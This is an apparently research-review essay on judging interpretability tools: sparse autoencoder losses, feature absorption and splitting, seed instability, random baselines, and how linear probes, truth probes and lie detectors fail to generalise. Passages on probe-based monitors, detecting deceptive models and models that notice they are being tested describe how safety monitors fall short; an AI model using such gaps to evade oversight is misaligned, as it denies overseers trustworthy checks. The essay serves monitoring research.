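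Pragmatists reply that a monitor need not explain anything. If counting words caught as many harmful requests as a probe, with as few false alarms, the company should count words. This seems right for requests that people can judge by reading them. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, an essay critical of the pragmatic view, agrees that probes are a reasonable tool for such cases, but objects to using them for properties that the text does not reveal, such as whether a model is being deceptive. In those cases nobody can check the labels or the probe's outputs without a better understanding of the network or better tests of its behaviour. According to the essay, the pragmatist has only moved the work of understanding the network from building the tool to validating it.

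Surface cues can matter even for an ordinary monitor, because they may stop working when the inputs change. The linear probe seemed adequate until Kramár and colleagues tested it on long prompts, where it failed. To discover or fix that failure, they had to know which new kinds of input to test, but they didn't need a theory of Gemini's concepts.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects more broadly that if researchers keep only the methods that beat prompting and other tools that ignore activations, they will select for high task scores over understanding. DeepMind's team partly anticipates this. It warns that a lie detector could excel on a benchmark by catching only explicit plans to lie, and it advises researchers to keep checking whether the proxy task still tracks the real goal. It also argues that a task can test understanding directly by requiring a researcher to make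 a falsifiable prediction about the model. That answers the objection only if researchers choose such tasks, and a company that needs a monitor has no particular reason to choose them.

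## Whether a low training loss shows that the right concepts were found

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so its loss could be very low even if none of its features matched a concept that the studied network uses. DeepMind's team, for example, lowered the reconstruction error of its sparse autoencoders but could not say what this had achieved. Some researchers still treat a low loss as a sign that the features are real, while others think it shows very little.

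### The loss and what it leaves out

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than an activation has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. If this is true, every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list:

1. The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E)$. For a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, $h$ has 2,304 numbers and $a$ might have 73,728. With ReLU, most features can be switched off completely.
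2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_D\, a + b_D$. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results.
3. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to lower the average, over activations from a large body of text, of

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could halve all the feature values and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the penalty without switching off any features.

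The penalty also lowers the values of features that are clearly present. Several newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values for each activation, BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per activation across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

None of these losses measures whether a dictionary has found sentiment, grammar or any other concept, so a low loss is only indirect evidence that it found the right ones. Treating it as evidence assumes that the network builds each activation from a few directions, and that a dictionary able to rebuild the activations from a few directions must have found the directions the network uses. The second assumption is weaker, because different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well.

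### Measuring the reconstruction

The size of the reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by their variance. The result is the unexplained variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and replacing every activation with the average activation gives an FVU of 1. Many papers instead report the explained variance, $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$.

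A small error can still matter if it falls on something the network needs. Loss recovered tests this by putting the reconstruction in place of the activation and running the rest of the network. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal cross-entropy when predicting the next token, $H^*$ its cross-entropy with the reconstruction and $H_{\text{ref}}$ its cross-entropy with some uninformative replacement, then

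$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{ref}} - H^*}{H_{\text{ref}} - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

The score depends on what replaces the layer's output. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 nats and the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If setting the layer's output to zero raises the loss to 10, the autoencoder recovers $6.8/7$, or 97%, of the increase. If replacing the output with its mean raises the loss only to 6, the same autoencoder recovers $2.8/3$, or 93%. The unrecovered share more than doubles, from 3% to 7%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses zeros, which give the higher score in this example.

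Either percentage can also make a sizeable increase in loss look small. If the loss rises by 0.2 nats, the geometric mean of the probability the network gives to the correct next token falls by 18%.

### Splitting and absorption

Two well-known faults of sparse autoencoders lower the loss, so better training won't remove them.

Feature absorption occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a network marks every mammal with a direction $m$ and adds a perpendicular direction $p$ for pigs, both of length 1. The activation for a cow is $m$, and the activation for a pig is $m + p$. Both of these dictionaries rebuild the two activations exactly:

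| Features and their directions | Active on a cow | Active on a pig | Penalty for the pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" ($m$) and "pig" ($p$) | Mammal, at 1 | Mammal and pig, both at 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| "Mammal except pig" ($m$) and "pig" ($(m+p)/\sqrt2$) | Mammal except pig, at 1 | Pig, at 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The first dictionary matches the network, but the second has the lower loss. In the second, the "pig" feature has absorbed the part of "mammal" that applies to pigs. An investigator who looks at texts about cows, dogs and whales will probably name the other feature "mammal" and not notice that it stays at zero for pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a feature for words beginning with S fires on all but an arbitrary 5% of them.

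Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary has room for more features and replaces a general feature with more specific ones. Suppose terriers have the activation $(1, 0.3)$ and hounds $(1, -0.3)$. A single "dog" feature along $(1, 0)$ leaves a squared error of 0.09 for each. Separate "terrier" and "hound" features leave no error, with only one feature active at a time, and raise the penalty by only 4%. Unless $\lambda$ is very large, the loss is lower with the two breed features than with the single "dog" feature. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, and we would learn nothing about the network from it.

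Splitting is not always a mistake, since a network may well distinguish terriers from hounds. But the level of detail depends on the dictionary width the researcher chose. Absorption is harder to justify because the feature no longer represents what its examples suggest.

### Reconstruction and practical tests

Karvonen and colleagues tested how well the usual training metrics predict other kinds of success. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The autoencoders had 4,000 to 65,000 features, with 20 to 1,000 active at a time. Each was scored on eight metrics, including explanation scores, absorption and several tests of whether a few features isolate a concept.

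One of these tests starts with a classifier meant to recognise people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers delete a few features related to gender, usually 20, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Another test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The network should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

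A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself, so the smallest has to learn general features. With fewer than 100 active features, this design ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction, and BatchTopK ranked first. But with 40 to 200 active features, the Matryoshka design was the best on five of the eight measures, including both of the tests just described.

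The effect of width is even stronger evidence against trusting the loss. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, their scores for loss recovered and explanation quality generally improved. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka one, and most designs also got worse at removing gender from the classifier. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. Choosing the width by reconstruction alone would have favored the dictionaries that isolate these concepts least well.

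A poor reconstruction is still a bad sign. The original ReLU design had the lowest loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on absorption and on three tests of isolating concepts. But small differences between good reconstructions are a poor guide to which design found the right concepts. The ranking of designs also depends on the network. The Matryoshka design's advantage in removing gender did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

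Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder features with the activations they come from. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic probe to them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

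Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods as a practitioner would, because taking the best of many autoencoder probes on the test data would have favoured the autoencoders. For each task, they selected the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly when they were available. A likely reason is that some of them scored highest on the validation data by luck.

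Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, so they tested training sets as small as two examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data. Autoencoder probes gave no improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also tried three tasks for which autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding errors in datasets, and matched the results with simpler methods.

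By the data-processing inequality, an autoencoder's features can't contain any information that the activation lacks. Their only possible advantage is to make a concept easier to find, which they should do if each concept has its own feature. But for most of these 113 concepts, probes trained on a handful of features did no better than probes trained on the raw activations. *AxBench* also found that simpler methods detected concepts better than autoencoders did.

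### Different features from different seeds

If minimizing the loss led to one correct list of features, two autoencoders trained in the same way should learn the same list. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights.

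An autoencoder's features are in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up across autoencoders. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

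TopK autoencoders with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while those with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on small groups of characters inside longer words.

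Two results count against the explanation that the network has more features than either dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. If that were right, wider dictionaries should overlap more, but they overlapped less. The share of features found by only one run should also fall towards zero as runs are added, but with nine autoencoders it was about 35%, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. However, nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, and wider dictionaries may overlap less simply because they split features in more ways.

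Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty in the formula above were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up activation space but isn't a complete list of the features a network uses. If a concept is missing from one trained autoencoder, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

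### Random networks and random directions

Researchers who accept that a low loss is not enough often use explanation scores. A language model reads texts on which a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will fire, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, a test that earlier researchers had applied to probes. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and randomised them in several ways, in one case keeping only the trained word embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

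In the largest model, the explanation scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smaller models, the trained network more clearly outperformed the random one. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction.

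The likely explanation is that a random network still gives each word a recognisable activation. A feature that fires only on the word "lion" is easy to describe and needs no learned computation. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as expected if features became more abstract, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not grow. The trained networks therefore had different features, but the average explanation score did not reflect the difference.

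Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the studied network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline kept the decoder directions at their random initial values throughout training, and another did the same with the encoder weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values.

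On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the paper's headline comparison puts these baselines close to fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts, as with Paris and Tokyo | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came from the soft-frozen baseline, which is far from random, although the abstract describes the baselines as constraining directions or activation patterns "to random values". A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still learn to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training the whole autoencoder clearly improved two measures. Explained variance dropped to about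 0.6 when the parts were completely frozen, and the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62 with a frozen decoder.

The probing result is more damaging. A probe on the single best feature was right 70% of the time both for a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder with 225 active features and for one with a frozen decoder. This is not very surprising, because the encoder computes the feature values and was still trained. But with a frozen encoder, accuracy was still 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among 73,728 features with random weights, some will match a given concept fairly well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems the right reading.

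### Data with known features

We can test whether a low loss goes with the right features only if we know what the right features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They then trained four designs with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, numbers that researchers would not know for a real network.

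In the more realistic version, some directions appeared in 1 activation in 16 and others in 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 (counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match), although it still explained about two thirds of the variance.

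In the uneven data, nearly all the directions the autoencoders recovered were common ones. The most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without learning the other directions, and leaving them out adds little to the training loss. Missing the rarer directions would be a serious limitation for anyone looking for a rare concept.

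These data have no relations between features, such as "pig" implying "mammal". This may put the Matryoshka design at a disadvantage, because its nested dictionaries are meant for such hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic relations would only make the task harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built larger artificial datasets that include correlated and hierarchical features. They also found that better reconstruction did not always mean better features. Autoencoders with a more elaborate encoder, based on a method called matching pursuit, lowered the reconstruction error by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

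### What the defenders claim

Most defenders of sparse autoencoders don't rely on the loss. Kenny Peng and colleagues state their position in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Barez and colleagues agree, as does DeepMind's team. On this view, Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong task, since all 113 of their concepts were already labeled.

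This is a good reply to the probing results, and it lowers the standard a feature has to meet. A feature that suggests a new hypothesis is useful even if it is split or partly absorbed, because the researcher can then collect labelled examples and test the hypothesis with a probe or an intervention. But the reply doesn't help with concepts the autoencoder misses, because nobody checks a hypothesis that no feature suggested. The experiments with seeds and artificial data both indicate that a single autoencoder misses many of them.

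Saurez and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the features are real. They trained autoencoders on sentences that described animals without naming their class, then gave the network the class names. Of the 32 most active features for each name, between 15 (mammals) and 25 (reptiles) were also among the 32 that fired most often on sentences about that class. This suggests that the features respond to meaning as well as wording. However, features that fire on any text about animals would also increase the overlap, so we would need to compare it with the overlap between, for example, "mammal" and sentences about fish.

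Other defenders expect better designs to solve the problem. The Matryoshka results support this view, since changing the loss reduced absorption. But the best design so far depends on the test. Matryoshka led most of the practical tests but recovered few of the artificial features, while TopK recovered the most but was among the less stable designs across seeds.

On artificial data, autoencoders with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in how many true features they had found, so a low training loss does not show that the right concepts were found. For a real network, an investigator would have to fix the description of a feature in advance and then show that the feature recurs across seeds, has no equivalent in an autoencoder trained on a randomized copy of the network, and alters the output as described when it alone is changed. Testing whether sparse autoencoders help with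 discovery would take a different experiment. One group of researchers would give a network an unusual property, and others would search for it without knowing what it was, some with a sparse autoencoder and some with only simpler tools. If the searchers with the autoencoder found such properties more often, that would show that it helps with discovery, whatever its loss.

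## Whether a criterion that works on one problem works on the next

When a probe has a reported AUC of 0.95, readers usually compare it with the AUCs of probes for other concepts and networks, assuming that the number means roughly the same thing each time. Several groups have tested this assumption by changing one part of the set-up, such as the images, the statements or the prompt, and keeping the rest fixed.

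### The images behind a concept activation vector

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied concept activation vectors for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in the image classifier ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. They also built a deliberately wrong probe for every concept. For "horse", the procedure was:

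1. Train an ordinary probe to tell images with horses from images without.
2. Run it on more images without horses until it has mistaken 50 of them for horses.
3. Train a second probe to tell those 50 images from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of them with horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. These wrong probes were still right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing gives 50%, so the wrong probes had about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

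This shows that a probe can reach 74% without training on a single example of its concept. It doesn't prove that the ordinary probes relied mainly on backgrounds. The second probe was trained on images selected with the first, so some similarity was inevitable, and a false positive may share real features with the concept, as a cow does with a horse.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random pictures that don't contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from the object itself:

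$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{m_i \cdot \phi_i^+}{\sum_{h,w}\phi^+_{i,h,w}}.$$

Here $\phi_i^+$ is a map of how much each position in image $i$ contributes to a "yes", with negative contributions set to zero, and $m_i$ is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe reacts to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image:

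$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the concept vector, with length 1, and $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the activation. These are the results for four of the ten kinds of probe they tested:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
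| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The probes trained on outlines have the lowest accuracy and the highest hard accuracy. All the hard accuracies are close to chance (0.5), although part of the drop may occur because the edited pictures don't look like ordinary photographs.

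The new measures don't have a fixed meaning either. If a probe drew its evidence evenly from the whole picture, its segmentation score would be 0.5 for a building that fills half the image and 0.02 for a ball that fills 2% of it. Even a meaningless vector gets a high robustness score, which would be about 0.992 for a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Hard accuracy and the segmentation score require an object with an outline, so they can't be used for a concept such as sentiment.

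In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network, which classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with different collections of labelled images. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one vector on images from ADE20k and another on images from Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, since two sets of images from a single collection would also give somewhat different vectors.

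Explanations of single neurons changed too. NetDissect labels each neuron with the concept that best matches the places in an image where the neuron is active. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on which of the two image collections it used, ADE20k or Pascal. For example, it labeled one neuron "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the scenes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, a detector's precision averaged over different thresholds, and adjusted it as if every concept and scene were equally common. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of them harder to detect than a bathroom. The comparison favoured scenes, because a whole network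 had been trained to recognise them while each concept got only a linear probe. Still, a network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first detecting screen doors if screen doors are much harder to detect.

### True and false statements

The performance of truth probes also depends on the choice of statements. Marks and Tegmark's probes did far better than Garg's wording floors on some new datasets and worse than chance on others.

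Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, were among the first to test such probes on negation. They trained small multilayer probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, using activations from the language model LLaMA 30B. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three late layers:

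| Test statements | Trained without negations | Trained with negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | |
| Negated scientific facts | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Company facts | 0.72–0.77 | |
| Negated company facts | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

The probes in the last column had also been trained on the original statements, which the researchers negated for the test. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data. A probe that gave the same output with or without the "not" would have been right on about 18% of the negated scientific facts, so the feature was probably more complicated than the truth of the statement without the "not".

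An online report, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a much larger comparison on Llama-2-13B-chat. It combined eight ways of fitting a linear probe with 18 training datasets and ten layers. This gave about 1,500 probes, each tested on all the datasets. It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on the same dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference of means, recovered 92.8%.

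Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are because it doesn't subtract chance. If the best probe trained on a difficult yes-or-no dataset is right 62% of the time, a coin toss recovers 50/62, or 81%, of that accuracy. A reader raised a similar objection, and the report's author replied that the reference accuracies had seemed sensible.

In the same comparison, the ranking of two methods also depended on the test data. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for the spread within each class, did better than the plain difference of means on the dataset it was trained on and worse on others. A researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had found the same thing. Choosing between the two methods by their scores on the training dataset would therefore favor the one that transfers less well.

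*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had a nearly perfect AUC on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they ranked almost every false one above every true one. By the middle layers, the probes handled negation well. The AUC on similar statements was about the same in both ranges of layers, so it could not be used to tell which probes would fail on negation.

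The choice of layer can't explain every disagreement about negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layer 52 and later in a 60-layer network, where one would expect them to do well if only depth mattered. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation had no effect on the AUC of linear or multilayer truth probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that truth probes for medical questions failed on negations and on text from a different source, but mostly still worked when the language changed between formal and informal.

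Truth probes can also fail when a statement takes more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, and one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore separated true from false statements about the longer lists, but mostly along a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists. The longer lists also made the sentences longer, which may account for part of the failure.

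When a probe fails on new statements, the network may still have a common truth direction that the training data didn't single out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement or lie they were trained on, but one probe's AUC fell to 0.28 on a broader dataset. A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, so the network has a shared direction. Transfer also depends on how the network was trained. Probes transferred better between flattering lies and other falsehoods in base models, which are trained only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them.

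A lie detector that works well on one kind of lie, even across many networks, may not work well on another, because a language model can say something false for many different reasons. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two kinds of activation probe on 31 networks prompted to lie. The probes did better on more capable networks, but both kinds did much worse on networks trained to hold a hidden belief.

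### The wording of the prompt

Poulis and colleagues found that adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the original. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much such changes in wording affect comparisons between networks for the concept of evaluation awareness, which is whether a language model detects that it is being tested.

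Researchers usually compute a direction as the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score this direction on new prompts and compare the scores of different models. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task inside the prompt was identical in every pair. Noël scored all the directions on the same 400 prompts by how far the AUC was from 0.5 at the best layer.

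The main experiment used four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across pairs, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher could therefore have concluded that larger models are more aware of tests, or less aware, depending on the wording she chose. Two earlier studies disagreed on this point, and their correlations both lie within that range.

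Correlations over four models are unstable, and Noël calculates that chance alone would often produce both positive and negative correlations. But the trend for a given pair was similar when Noël divided the test prompts in half and measured it on each half (a reliability of 0.874, after a correction for the smaller samples). Both signs also appeared in two other model families, one of which had six sizes.

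The directions varied in the same way. Two directions made with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions made with different pairs of framings averaged 0.37. This comparison, which the image study lacks, shows that sampling noise did not cause the variation here.

Noël also estimated how reliably the score ranks models, using a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

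$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{framing}}$ is the variance that arises because models respond differently to different framings, $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance that arises because they respond differently to different sets of tasks, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ sets of tasks. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable ranking. With one pair of framings and one set of tasks, the value was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

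Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance in the scores. The prompt may hide large differences, or the four models may be about equally aware of tests. In either case, one pair of framings is not enough to rank them.

Two controls raise further doubts about what the scores measure. The first used directions from an earlier study, which had computed each one by averaging the differences between paired prompts. Noël reversed the signs of these differences at random, which removes any consistent information about testing. The resulting directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

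In the second, a classifier that only counted words could separate the 400 test prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Unlike the probes, it learned from labels on the same kind of prompt, so its score can't be compared directly with theirs. But test prompts contained words such as "choice" far more often than ordinary prompts did, and any direction that responds to multiple-choice questions would score well.

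One published result held up when Noël corrected for the choice of the best layer, the only correction possible with the available data. Another study had reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and size across 15 models, and the correction lowered it only to 0.561.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can also fail when every concept in the test is familiar but the combination is new. Suppose a network has two numbers in which to store three concepts, and adds up the directions of those that are present:

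$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0, 1), \qquad a_3 = (-0.8, -0.6).$$

The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, with the activation $(1, 1)$, and concepts 2 and 3 together, with the activation $(-0.8, 0.4)$. A probe for concept 1 that puts its boundary halfway between them has the score

$$s = 1.8\,(h_1 - 0.1) + 0.6\,(h_2 - 0.7).$$

The probe is right on all the training data. But concepts 1 and 3 together give the activation $(0.2, -0.6)$, for which $s = -0.6$, so the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as absent. A probe that used only the sign of the first number would be right in all three cases, but it fits the training data no better.

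If the investigator knew the three directions, she could instead work out which of them add up to the activation. The only way to make $(0.2, -0.6)$ from positive amounts of at most two directions is $a_1 + a_3$. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this approach on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. For each activation, they ran a new search for a few directions that would rebuild it, then trained a classifier on the result. They tested the classifier on combinations of concepts that they had left out of the training data.

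With the true directions, accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97 for every number of concepts. When the method had to learn the directions from the data, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. With many more concepts, it failed to find the right directions and did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders were not consistently better than linear probes. Giving an autoencoder the better search method barely helped, because its directions were wrong.

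Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the method on eight text datasets with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. It averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These datasets didn't withhold any combinations, so the results don't show whether the method handles new combinations in real language models. Negation is perhaps the closest natural test of that, since it combines a familiar statement with a familiar word.

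### Which scores fail on which problems

| Kind of problem | Scores that can mislead | A check that would reveal it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced: the concept is rare, or more common in one dataset than another | Accuracy, F1, information in bits | Precision at the frequency expected in use | Arithmetic |
| Graded: the concept comes in degrees | Accuracy, F1 and AUC with yes-or-no labels | Correlation with the degree within each class | Inference, with a worked example |
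| Compositional: familiar concepts occur in new combinations | Any score on familiar combinations | Accuracy on combinations left out of training | Experiments on artificial data; inference for language models |
| Entangled: a cue accompanies the concept | Accuracy, AUC, selectivity, description length | Test data in which the cue is constant or reversed | Experiments for accuracy and AUC; inference for the other two |

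Label imbalance can change a probe's scores a lot even when its error rates stay the same. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' collections, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Suppose a probe detects 80% of the dogs in both and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. Its precision is then 69% on Pascal and 7% on ADE20k, and its F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.14. Information in bits isn't comparable across the two collections either, because it can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is 0.53 bits on Pascal and 0.05 on ADE20k. AUC could be the same on both, but it would not show that most of the detections on ADE20k are wrong.

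Suppose the concept is graded, such as politeness, and people rate requests from 0 to 10, with all ratings equally common. The investigator counts everything above 5 as polite. A probe that gives one score to all the polite requests and a lower score to all the others has perfect accuracy and a perfect AUC, although it can't distinguish a 6 from a 10. Even its R-squared would be 0.75 if its two outputs were 2.5 and 7.5, the average ratings of the two groups. Checking the correlation between score and rating within each group would reveal the problem, because the probe's score doesn't vary there. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compare raw scores for a related reason, since yes-or-no answers can hide large changes in a probe's confidence.

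Most of the standards handle entangled cues poorly. If nearly all the horses in a dataset stand on grass, a grass detector does well on "horse" and poorly on random labels, so its selectivity is high. If grass is easier to learn than horses, the grass detector also gives a shorter description length. A floor helps only if the investigator included grass among the simple inputs. An intervention can also mislead if the network itself uses grass to recognise horses, because changing the grass direction would then change the output as expected.

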